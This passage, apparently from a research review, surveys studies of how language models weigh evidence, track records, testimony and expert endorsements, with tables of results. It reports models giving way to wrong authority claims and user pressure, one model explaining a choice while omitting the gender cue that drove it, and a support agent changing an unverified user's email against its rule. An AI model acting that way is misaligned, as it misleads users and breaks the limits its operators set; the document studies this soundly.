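*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this firmness with coin tosses, because probability theory gives an exact answer. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should give heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 0.50. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

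The researchers gave nine open-weight models 64 tosses in one of two forms. The record listed every toss in order, and the summary gave only the totals, such as 27 heads and 37 tails. They then added 16 new tosses and asked for an estimate. By varying the share of heads in the old and new tosses, they worked out how strongly the final estimate followed each:

> final estimate = *c* + *a* × (share of heads in old tosses) + *S* × (share of heads in new tosses)
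>
> worth of the old evidence = 16 × *a* ÷ *S*

Li and colleagues call this value the "weight of the belief", but its unit is new tosses, not decibans. For an ideal observer, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the 64 old tosses are worth exactly 64 new ones. If a model's *a* is 0.50 and its *S* is 0.35, the old tosses are worth only about 23 new ones.

Across the nine models, the 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. The wording of the question also mattered, although an ideal observer would answer both versions from the same estimate. The table shows three of the models, with their sizes in billions of parameters:

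| Model | Heads expected in 100 tosses: record | Heads expected in 100 tosses: summary | Chance of heads on next toss: record | Chance of heads on next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Li and colleagues also replaced the old tosses with testimony, in which a source with a stated record of accuracy reported the coin's chance of heads. This part of the study comes closest to comparing types of evidence. When they asked six of the models how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, one model did not revise the reported figure, and the others treated the report as worth 11 to 288 tosses. When they asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, the range was 4 to 54. The two questions are equivalent, but they give very different estimates of how many observations a source's report is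 worth to these models.

Reasoning removed most of the difference between records and summaries. When three of the models reasoned before answering, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given as a record or a summary. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. When the tosses were given as a record, 21% to 36% of the answers did not match the true counts, mostly because the model had miscounted and then used the wrong number.

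Some proprietary models did well with little or no reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning off, treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, which cannot turn its reasoning off completely, treated them as worth 66 whether they were given as a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off, treated them as worth 67 to 72 when given as a record but only 39 to 49 when given as a summary.

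Coin tosses make this precision possible because every toss is independent and counts equally. But in medicine, a cohort study of 20,000 patients does not deserve ten times the weight of a trial with 2,000, because enlarging a cohort does not reduce its confounding. A model that pooled patients as these models pooled tosses would give the cohort far too much weight. Even with coins, the reasoning models did not agree on how to use testimony. Some ignored the source once they had new tosses, some mixed its figure with the tosses according to its accuracy, and others calculated the probability that the source was right.

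The experiment's design is still useful for testing types of evidence. After showing the model either the trial or the stories, a researcher can add the same contrary study and measure how far the model's probability moves back. There would be no exact right answer to compare this shift with, but the result would show whether two equal probabilities are equally resistant to contrary evidence.

### Credible, coincidental and contradictory evidence

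Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, with a wider range of evidence. They took science questions, trivia and arithmetic problems that came with a correct explanation and altered the explanation in several ways. They then recorded each model's answer and its confidence in that answer. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

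| Evidence in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Original explanation | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Original plus sentences contradicting half of it | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| About half of the original | 0.948 | 82% |
| Coincidental: the right answer from a guess or vague memory | 0.902 | 88% |
| Conflicting: every sentence replaced by a false one | 0.875 | 67.5% |
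| Irrelevant: the explanation for a different question | 0.861 | 70% |

Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence more than false evidence did, although it should have left confidence unchanged. One reason may be that the irrelevant text was still about science. When Kim and colleagues used text from a completely different field, confidence and accuracy were closer to what they had been without evidence.

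Coincidental evidence, in which the text reports someone's lucky guess, raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 percentage points but slightly lowered its stated confidence. The model seems to have used the guess without treating it as a reason to be more confident. This could be sensible if the model recognized the answer as correct once it saw it, but a researcher who looked only at stated confidence would conclude that the guess did not help.

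Contradictions had little effect on the models as long as the original explanation was also present. The models may have known enough from training to pick out the true sentences, so contradictions might have more effect when the text is about an invented drug.

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues kept the right answer in every text and varied how reliable the support was. They compared reputable sources with anonymous posts, controlled experiments with a witness's observation, newer findings with older ones, and detailed accounts with vague ones. The models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger. They also answered more accurately with experiments than with a witness's account, but less accurately with reputable sources than with anonymous posts. Language models wrote these texts, so the wording could account for some of the differences.

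Measuring the weight of evidence in decibans requires asking about the same claim each time, as Igoe and colleagues did. A model's confidence in whatever answer it gives cannot simply be converted into decibans, because false evidence may make it switch answers. The confidence figures before and after the switch refer to different claims, and they can be close even though the answer has changed.

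### Whether a stated probability is a belief

All these measurements are more useful if the number a model states also guides its other answers. Kim and colleagues compared the model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to the words of its answer and with how often it repeated the answer when asked several times. The three measures did not always agree. For example, stronger evidence raised stated confidence and the rate of repetition but not the word probabilities.

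*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. When asked how likely it was to choose each option, a model gave probabilities that differed from those behind its actual choices. But a model could predict its own choices badly and still give a meaningful probability that a drug works.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a stricter test. If a model's stated probability captures everything it believes about a claim, then also knowing the model's choices should not improve predictions of whether the claim is true. Suppose a model gives each of 100 tablets a 0.60 chance of working and recommends 50 of them. If the recommended tablets work more often than the rest, the model chose them using information that its stated probabilities left out.

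The most encouraging result is from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They inferred a model's underlying belief from many of its responses to the same case, then checked how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. For the best models, it recovered over 90%. For weak models, it recovered much less, and the underlying belief was less closely related to what the models did.

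A strong model's stated probability is therefore a reasonable measure of its belief, if "belief" means whatever best predicts its other answers and choices. With weak models, a researcher should measure choices as well. Even for a strong model, a figure such as 5.4 decibans applies to one wording of the question, and the coin experiments show that an equivalent wording can give a different figure.

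## Checking the stated ranking against behaviour

A model can rank trials above personal stories when asked and still give the answer the story supports when the two conflict. Comparing its stated ranking with the one revealed by its answers on the same items shows whether this happens. A gap between the rankings can come from the questions as well as from the model, so explaining it takes further tests.

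### Comparing the two rankings

The items on Quenavil and Dorsenil can measure both the model's stated ranking and the ranking its behaviour shows. In one session, the model reads the two documents and answers which tablet prevents more attacks. In another, it reads the same documents and answers which one gives stronger evidence. If the researcher instead measured the stated ranking with a general question, such as whether trials are better than cohort studies, any difference between the two rankings might come from the topic or the details of the documents.

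The sessions have to be separate, or one answer can influence the other. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, warn that models tend to stay consistent with what they said earlier in a chat. A model that has just called the trial stronger may favour it for that reason alone.

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well the two rankings agree. For *n* types of evidence without ties,

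> ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a type's two ranks. Suppose a model states the order review, trial, cohort study, expert opinion, story, while its choices give the order trial, review, cohort study, story, expert opinion. Four types have moved by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. That is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because 8 of the 120 possible orders of five types would score 0.8 or more, about one in 15.

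The correlation also doesn't show which types changed places. Preferring a story to an expert may matter much more than swapping a review with a trial, if the model gives the review and the trial almost equal weight. A researcher should also list the reversals among the ten pairs, counting only those in which the model has a clear preference both times, as Schuster and colleagues did with sources.

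Even a perfectly consistent model would rarely score 1, because both rankings contain noise. If each test correlates at 0.8 with a repeat of itself, two tests of the same underlying ranking should correlate at only about 0.8. Running each test twice, with new topics the second time, shows how much agreement to expect.

### Three causes of a gap

Suppose a model ranks trials above cohort studies when asked, but its answer about migraine tablets follows the cohort study rather than the trial. It may have misjudged the evidence, for example by failing to identify a trial whose description never uses the word "trial". Asking the model which document gives stronger evidence would expose this mistake.

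The model may instead have judged the trial to be stronger and then answered on some other basis, such as the order of the documents. To find out, the researcher swaps the two conclusions, so that the trial favours the other tablet, and measures

> swap effect = P(Quenavil | trial favours Quenavil) − P(Quenavil | trial favours Dorsenil)

The swap effect is 100 percentage points for a model that always chooses the option the trial favours, and 0 for one whose choices don't depend on the type of evidence. Suppose a model identifies the trial as stronger in 98% of items, but chooses Quenavil 70% of the time when the trial favours it and 62% of the time when the cohort study does. Its swap effect is 8 points, so it identifies the better evidence but makes little use of it when choosing. The design for five evidence types already includes both versions of every item, so measuring the swap effect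 needs no extra prompts.

A gap can also appear because the two tests use different questions. The answer to "Which study is stronger evidence?" depends mostly on method, while the answer to "Which tablet prevents more attacks?" also depends on the studies' results and the model's prior information. If the trial shows a tiny advantage for one tablet in children and the cohort study shows a large advantage for the other in adults, a model could reasonably rate the trial as stronger evidence and still recommend the second tablet to an adult.

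### Recognizing a better track record and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* distinguishes whether a model can identify a cue when asked (recognition) from how much changing the cue alters its answer (influence). The researchers tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios, varying the sources and the reports rather than the type of study. In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a binder at 10:00. Two observers later disagree about whether it is in the upper or lower cabinet, and the model has to say which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The prompt also lists eight earlier reports from each observer, with the result of a trusted check on each report. One observer was right seven times and the other four.

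The researchers swapped the two track records, left everything else the same, and measured the effect of the swap. In a separate session, they asked the model which observer had been right more often, so it never saw its own answer when it chose a location.

They made three other comparisons in the same way. For independence, two messengers passed on reports that came either from one original observation or from two. For text order, the trusted record appeared before or after the later reports. For event time, the reports described the situation either at 08:00, before the trusted record, or at 12:00, after it. The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. All figures except those for recognition are percentage-point changes in the model's choices. A negative figure for text order means the model favoured whatever came last.

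| Model | Recognized the better track record | Track records swapped | Two observations instead of one | Text order | Event time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 20.0 | −8.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | −43.7 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | −13.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | −2.3 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 58.0 |
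| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 | −0.2 | 99.8 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the observer with the better record, but its choice of observer never changed when the records were swapped. GPT-6 Sol identified the better record every time and always switched to the observer who had it. All six models scored close to 100% on recognition, so failure to identify the better observer cannot explain why they differ so much. In Qwen3.5-27B, the swap effect was still 0.7 points when the researchers counted only the scenarios in which the model had identified the better observer both times.

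A model can score 99% on recognition and still have a shallow grasp of the records, though. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.5-27B never answered that they were equal, while GPT-6 Sol did so 99% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B also gave both observers' exact scores correctly in only 54.5% of cases. When the researchers added the exact scores to the prompt, its swap effect rose from 0.3 points to 21.7 in that set of scenarios, so part of its problem may have been a vague grasp of the records. Qwen3.8-27B's swap effect was still 0 after the same addition.

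The results for independence are more encouraging. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second messenger pass on the same report changed them by 5.7, but a second observation changed them by 58.7. This makes sense, because only the second observation adds evidence. However, the size of the effect depends on the scenario, so researchers can't measure the weight of independence in a model's choices once and reuse it. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42.3 points in this comparison, but by only 0.7 in another set of scenarios that varied independence along with track records and the quality of the evidence.

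Text order gives no information about where the binder is, yet it affected Qwen3.5-27B far more than the track records did. All six models responded to event time, which is relevant because a report about 12:00 can replace a record from 10:00, but a report about 08:00 cannot.

### Why the largest effect is not the right answer

The disputed scenarios have no correct answer, so a swap effect of 100 points is not a perfect score. If the two observers' true accuracies are seven in eight and four in eight, their reports alone favour the better observer's location by odds of 7 to 1, and always following that observer makes sense. But eight reports are a small sample, and the observers' evidence in these scenarios showed only part of the label that identifies the binder, so giving more weight to the trusted record from 10:00 would not clearly be wrong.

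Ignoring track records completely is harder to defend. Qwen3.8-27B always gave the right answer when the researchers added a trusted record of the situation at 14:00, so a general failure to follow the scenario does not explain why it ignored them.

Some of the difference between models may come from their settings. The Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off, while GPT-6 Sol and the other commercial models ran on their providers' settings. A fairer comparison would test each model with and without reasoning.

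Models also differ in how they respond when a prompt states how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the prompt described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model adopted 1% of the wrong answers at 20% reliability and 59% at 90%. A Qwen model adopted between 26% and 28% at every level, so it did sometimes follow the source, but the stated reliability made no difference to how often.

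### Making a recognized cue matter

The researchers behind *What Counts as Evidence?* then tried to increase the influence of track records without adding new evidence. They placed extra text just before the final question and tested three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios. One version contained irrelevant text of similar length, to show what any addition would do. Another restated the relevant facts in prose. A third organized the same facts into a ledger, with entries for each source and its evidence. The last version added a rule to the ledger telling the model to consider track records, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and not to decide on text order alone. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, ignoring the direction of the order effect:

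| Text added before the question | Track records swapped | Two observations instead of one | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 65.6 | 16.0 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 44.8 | 6.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 54.2 | 2.1 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 73.4 | 1.7 |

Restating the facts gave the track records some influence, and the rule gave them much more. Putting the facts in a ledger instead of prose hardly changed the effect of the track records. Qwen3.6-27B followed a similar pattern. Its swap effect rose from 4.6 points to 13.6 with the facts in prose and to 65.0 with the rule.

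The rule names track records, so the last increase partly measures how well the model follows instructions. But the increase also shows that the model could use the track records and did not by default. A researcher who wants to know a model's ordinary ranking should leave such rules out of the prompt, while a company that wants better answers might include one.

In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, the swap effect for track records never exceeded 0.6 points, even with the rule, but the rule raised the model's response to a second observation from 36.2 points to 58.2. The extra text also made the model more sensitive to order, whatever the text contained. An instruction that fixes a weakness in one model may therefore do nothing for the same weakness in another.

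### Poor estimates and unused estimates

A prompt that lists track records gives the model everything it needs to compare the sources. With real news sites, the model has to remember how reliable each one is, which adds another way to fail. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated poor estimates of reliability from a failure to apply them. In one version of their test, each model rated the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before deciding how far to revise its own answer to a numerical question. They then calculated three correlations:

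| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's reliability ratings and an outside score | 0.41 |
| The size of the model's revisions and the outside score | 0.089 |
| The size of the model's revisions and its own ratings | 0.46 |

The first figure shows that the models' estimates of reliability were only moderately accurate. The last figure shows that the models' revisions followed their own ratings much more closely than they followed the outside score, but still loosely. Inaccurate ratings and revisions that only loosely followed them therefore both contributed to the weak response to reliable sources.

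Ashkinaze and colleagues treat the gap between 0.46 and 1 as a failure to apply the ratings, which probably overstates the failure. They measured a revision as the raw difference between two answers, so a question about millions of people allows much larger revisions than one about percentages, however well the model uses the source. Their other measure avoids this problem by comparing two sources on the same question with the same distortion of the true answer. In the basic test, without ratings, the more reliable source produced the larger revision 51% to 52% of the time (chance is 50%), so the response to reliability was weak even on matched questions.

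The design could also make the models look more consistent than they are. They gave the rating and the revised answer in the same response, and the prompt told them to revise more for reliable sources. The 0.46 therefore measures how closely they followed a rating they had just written and been told to use. In ordinary use they would have neither the rating nor the instruction.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured whether models revised more when a claim would bring them closer to the truth. The correlation between the two rose from 0.08 in GPT-4o to 0.22 in GPT-5, and GPT-5 also kept its correct answers more often. But the correlation between revisions and the source's reliability fell from 0.06 to 0.03. Across the matched pairs of older and newer models, the only clear improvement in the correlation with source reliability was from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. One explanation they suggest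 is that better reasoning helps a model judge whether a claim fits what it knows, whereas judging a source requires knowledge about that source. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so the result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

A single reliability score per site also doesn't capture how a site's reliability varies by subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible on drugs than on films. They used only news sites to limit this problem, but a newspaper can still be more reliable on politics than on medicine.

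### When the model may answer "it depends"

Allowing neutral answers can change the measured gap between stated and revealed rankings more than changing the model does. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mind the Gap* with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For the stated ranking, they asked the models which of two values should take priority. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions, each supported by different values. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which work much like Bradley–Terry scores, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

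When the models had to choose in both tests, the correlation between their stated rankings and their behaviour varied widely from model to model. When only the stated test also offered "equal" and "it depends", the correlation generally rose, from about 0.2 to 0.7 in Llama 3.1 405B. When both tests offered neutral answers, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

Neither change means that the models became more or less consistent. Mahajan and colleagues removed neutral answers before ranking the values, so a neutral option in the stated test filtered out comparisons in which the model had no firm preference. The remaining comparisons were more likely to match its choices. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers almost every time, which left too few choices for a stable ranking. A correlation near zero is then weak evidence of whether the model acts on its values.

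Neutral answers could easily leave too few pairs to rank five types of evidence. If a model answers "it depends" for seven of the ten pairs, the other three cannot connect all five types in one ranking. The researcher should report how often the model gave a neutral answer and which pairs are left, and should not calculate a correlation from so few pairs. Forced choices are still useful for the revealed ranking if the researcher doesn't treat every choice as a firm preference.

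Among the 16 models with published capability scores, more capable models showed closer agreement between their stated answers and their behaviour when only the stated test allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). When both tests forced a choice, there was no such relationship. The format of the stated question can therefore affect whether a researcher finds that the gap between statements and behaviour shrinks as models improve.

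Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into the instructions for the dilemmas and told the model to follow it strictly. This helped a few models and made many worse, including all those in the Claude family. The evidence rule worked much better for the two larger Qwen models, perhaps because it is easier to apply than a ranking of 16 values.

### When small changes of context shift the choice

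Changing a detail of a scenario can reverse a choice that seemed to follow a general principle. Gu and colleagues asked 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and paired them with specific scenarios. They measured how much the share of answers supporting a principle changed between the general question and the scenarios. The average change was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions.

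In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve into two. In another, it answered that people put looks before money when choosing a partner. Playing a man called Peter, it chose the more attractive partner, but playing a woman called Kate, it chose the one with the higher income. Its explanation for Kate's choice cited compatibility and did not mention gender, the only difference between the prompts.

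The example of Peter and Kate is good evidence that an irrelevant or biased cue affected the choice. The car example is weaker because the general question and the scenario were not equivalent. Someone who accepts one death to save five need not accept two. This kind of mismatch probably also explains some of the average shift of 37 points. Similarly, a model that ranks trials above cohort studies but favours a careful cohort study over a badly run trial has not contradicted itself. A fairer test would keep the quality of the studies the same and change something that should not matter, such as the name of the tablet.

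Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *AI Revealed Preferences*, arguing that choices in hypothetical scenarios are not revealed preferences because they have no consequences. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they chose, such as sorting a short list or a long one alphabetically. This criticism applies less to tests of how models rank evidence. People use models to answer questions from documents, so a model's answer to such a question is already the behaviour of interest. The criticism applies more to a question like "Which study would you rely on?" A researcher could follow that question by having the model write its advice using only the study it picked.

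### Whether the gap comes from the format

These results support the objection that a gap between stated and revealed rankings is an artefact of how researchers ask. A poor measure can also make people look less consistent than they are. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people first said which qualities they valued in AI responses and then rated responses from several models. Their priorities matched their ratings better when other participants had judged each model's strength on a quality than when the researchers estimated it from features of the text.

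The objection is weaker when the test swaps track records. Both versions have the same question, answer options and layout, so a general preference for one answer cancels out. As in the tests of source preference, a strong position bias could still hide the effect, but that does not seem to explain Qwen3.5-27B's result. Adding irrelevant text reduced the model's order effect from 41.8 points to 16.0, but its response to track records stayed close to zero.

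Another flaw in the format could matter more. The Qwen models always gave their most probable answer, and the researchers recorded only that answer. If swapping the records lowered the probability of "upper cabinet" from 0.95 to 0.60, the answer would stay the same and the measured swap effect would be zero. Qwen3.8-27B's result therefore shows that the track records did not change its choices, but they may still have changed its probabilities. Researchers could settle this by measuring the change in log-odds, which is possible with open-weight models like Qwen.

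The gap also appears in other formats. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for numbers, so their models could revise an answer slightly instead of choosing a side, but the models still responded weakly to reliable sources. To check whether the models were discounting the claims as hearsay, they told two of the models that a web search had confirmed what the site said, or showed them the claim as a search result. Neither wording significantly changed the correlation with reliability. Letting models decline to answer barely changed the ranking of sources that Schuster and colleagues found.

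The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the format, but the finding that some models recognize a cue and make little use of it is more robust. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) studies choices between options with several attributes. The researchers could use two models' other choices to predict much of what they would choose, but the attribute the models named as decisive only partly matched the one that drove the choice. This was true with six attributes as well as four.

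A researcher can check the stated test by using a model trained to weigh factors in a known way. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using particular weights for different attributes, then asked the models how much weight they gave each one. The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 in GPT-4o and 0.50 in GPT-4o mini. Training on examples of accurate reports improved both correlations. The same method would work for evidence. If a model trained to give trials three times the weight of cohort studies reported equal weights, researchers would know the report was wrong.

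## Testing for deference to authority

A model may be right to change its answer when an expert disagrees, because the expert's opinion is evidence. How much weight that opinion deserves depends on how often the expert is right and how sure the model already was. Authority bias means giving a claim more weight because of its author's status than that status warrants, so researchers need a standard for how much a model should defer before they can say that it defers too much.

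### When deference is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7. An expert who gets 90% of such questions right then says B. Either A is correct and the expert is wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, or B is correct and the expert is right, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability of A is now 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. For a model with confidence *p* in A and an expert with accuracy *r*, the formula is

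> P(A | expert says B) = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

If the expert is right only 60% of the time, the probability of A falls to about 0.61. The model should switch to B when the 90% expert disagrees and keep A, with less confidence, when the 60% expert does. The 90% expert's opinion provides 9.5 decibans of evidence for B, and the 60% expert's provides 1.8. In general, B becomes more probable than A when the expert's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in A. A model that is 99% sure of a sum should keep its answer when the 90% expert disagrees, though its confidence should fall to about 92%.

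An expert's reliability varies by subject, so their accuracy has to be measured on the same kind of question. Diagnosing migraine, for example, is a different task from predicting whether a new tablet will work.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse. If the expert's opinion lowers a model's probability for A from 0.70 to 0.35, the model is treating the expert as correct about 81% of the time. The model defers too much if such experts are actually correct 60% of the time, and too little if they are correct 95% of the time.

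### Endorsing wrong answers and right ones

In the usual, simpler test, researchers give a model multiple-choice questions, add a line in which someone endorses a wrong answer, and vary that person's rank. They then measure how much accuracy falls and whether the model becomes more confident. The test grew out of 2024 work by Guiming Chen and colleagues and by Jiayi Ye and colleagues on language models as judges of other models' answers.

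A model that gave expert opinion exactly the right weight would do badly on this test. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 70 of them right, while a physician would get 90 right. In ordinary use, the model should switch to the physician's answer whenever they disagree, which would raise its score to 90. If researchers have the physician endorse a wrong answer to every question, the model would score 0 by following the same policy.

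Endorsements of right answers are needed for comparison, because they show what the model gains by deferring. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with endorsements of both right and wrong answers to questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once without an endorsement and eight times with one, as people at four levels of expertise each endorsed the right answer once and a wrong answer once. The endorsement gave only the person's rank and chosen answer, so it contained no argument that could persuade the model.

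The table shows the accuracy of a small DeepSeek-R1 model on questions from medical licensing exams. Without an endorsement, it got 54.3% right.

| Endorser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% | −10.8 |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% | −1.6 |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% | 20.9 |
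| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% | 73.7 |

The model clearly responded to rank. Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but the physician's endorsements would improve the model's accuracy as long as physicians get more than about 48% of such questions right. If the physician were right 90% of the time, the model would score about 85%, compared with 54.3% on its own.

The model's response to first-year students is harder to justify. Their endorsements lowered its accuracy whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong, and lowered it more when the answer was right. The model evidently treated a student's choice as a reason to avoid that answer, which makes sense only if first-year students do worse than guessing. It may have learned from exam questions and stories that a student's suggestion is often included so that it can be corrected.

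In Qwen-2.5-14B, even a wrong endorsement from a first-year student raised accuracy on these questions by 18 points over the baseline, so adding any line to the prompt probably changed how the model answered. Comparing right endorsements with wrong ones, rather than with the baseline, also cancels most of this effect, much as swapping two observers' track records did in the binder scenarios.

Mammen and colleagues found that models were least resistant to endorsements in algebra, which they call the most objective subject. But the models got only 18% to 36% of the algebra questions right without help, and guessing among five options gets 20%. A model that is almost guessing should follow a professor. The researchers also took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so even the reasoning models couldn't work through the problem first. The results therefore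 don't show whether reasoning makes a model less likely to follow a mistaken expert.

They also report that wrong endorsements from high-ranking experts often made models more confident, as measured by a fall in entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the answers). This is dangerous when the expert is wrong, but becoming more confident can be the correct response to an endorsement. In the two-answer example, the model started out 70% sure of A and should end up 79% sure of B after the expert endorses B.

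### Separating judgment from willingness to give way

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) applied the same pressure towards right and wrong answers. They measured how well a model tells the two situations apart separately from how willing it is to give way in general. They used questions that each model answered the same way several times. A simulated user then disagreed with the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In some conversations the user claimed expertise, and in others cited a textbook without saying what was in it.

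Their measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty:

> *d′* = *z*(share of right challenges accepted) − *z*(share of wrong challenges accepted)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts 84% of right challenges and 50% of wrong ones has a *d′* of about 1. A model that accepts fewer challenges overall, 50% of right ones and 16% of wrong ones, also has a *d′* of about 1. The two models distinguish right challenges from wrong ones equally well, but a test with only wrong challenges would make the second model look much better.

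Two GPT-6 models were best at telling right challenges from wrong ones, with a *d′* of 1.5 to 1.8, and accepted at most 25% of the wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a *d′* below 0.9 under every kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 96% to 100% of challenges, right or wrong. Citing a textbook, rather than simply disagreeing, made five of the seven models more willing to give way and four of them worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones. More forceful wording generally had little further effect, though it made the GPT-6 models give way less often.

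Basta and colleagues also tried an instruction to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. When the user claimed authority, the instruction reduced Llama's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced acceptance of right challenges from 99% to 38%. It therefore mostly made Llama less likely to change its answer, whether the challenge was right or wrong. Testing only wrong challenges would have made the instruction look almost completely effective. The right and wrong challenges had to use different questions, which may have differed in difficulty, so *d′* describes a model's performance on those questions rather than a fixed trait.

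How readily a model changed its answers under pressure did not predict whether it would break a rule under pressure. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only for verified users. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never broke this rule. Ministral 3B broke it in 36% of conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority, compared with at most 5% under any other kind of pressure.

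### Radiologists and judges

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested five commercial models on 200 cases, half with images and half with text only. The models had to name a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Each case appeared on its own, then with a remark that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and then with a statement that an oral and maxillofacial radiologist considered the finding consistent with the same wrong diagnosis. These are the averages over the five models:

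| Added to the case | Correct diagnoses | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.8% | 89.6% |
| Unattributed remark | 47.8% | 78.0% |
| Radiologist's statement | 35.5% | 76.7% |

The radiologist's statement lowered accuracy about twice as much as the unattributed remark did. Gemini 3 was the most accurate model without a hint, but its accuracy fell by half, from 65.0% to 32.5%. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy fell the least, from 59.5% to 44.0%.

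The drop to 35.5% shows that these models would often repeat a specialist's mistake, but not that they trusted specialists too much. Two radiologists independently diagnosed the 200 cases and agreed on 193. They had also reviewed the questions, which probably helped, but specialists are almost certainly more reliable on these cases than models that get 59% right. Geduk and colleagues tested only wrong endorsements, so a model that deferred to radiologists as much as their reliability warrants would have followed them nearly every time and scored close to zero. The results also cannot show how many of the models' own errors a radiologist would have corrected.

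With no hint, the models stated slightly higher confidence in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. This difference disappeared after the radiologist's statement, so a dentist could not have used the stated confidence to find the cases in which the radiologist had misled the model.

Authority does not always have the largest effect. Geduk and colleagues cite a preprint that tested five frontier models with nine kinds of user. The models gave way in only 7.1% of cases, most often to vulnerable users such as medical students. The preprint varied who the user was, whereas the radiologist was a third party.

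Reasoning before answering might help a model catch an expert's mistake. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by adding false claims of authority to wrong answers and showing them to three ordinary models and two that reason first. On questions with factual answers, average accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points, depending on the subject. When the models judged which of two responses people had preferred, average accuracy stayed about the same on three datasets and rose by 8 points on the fourth. Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation may have prompted the models to check more carefully.

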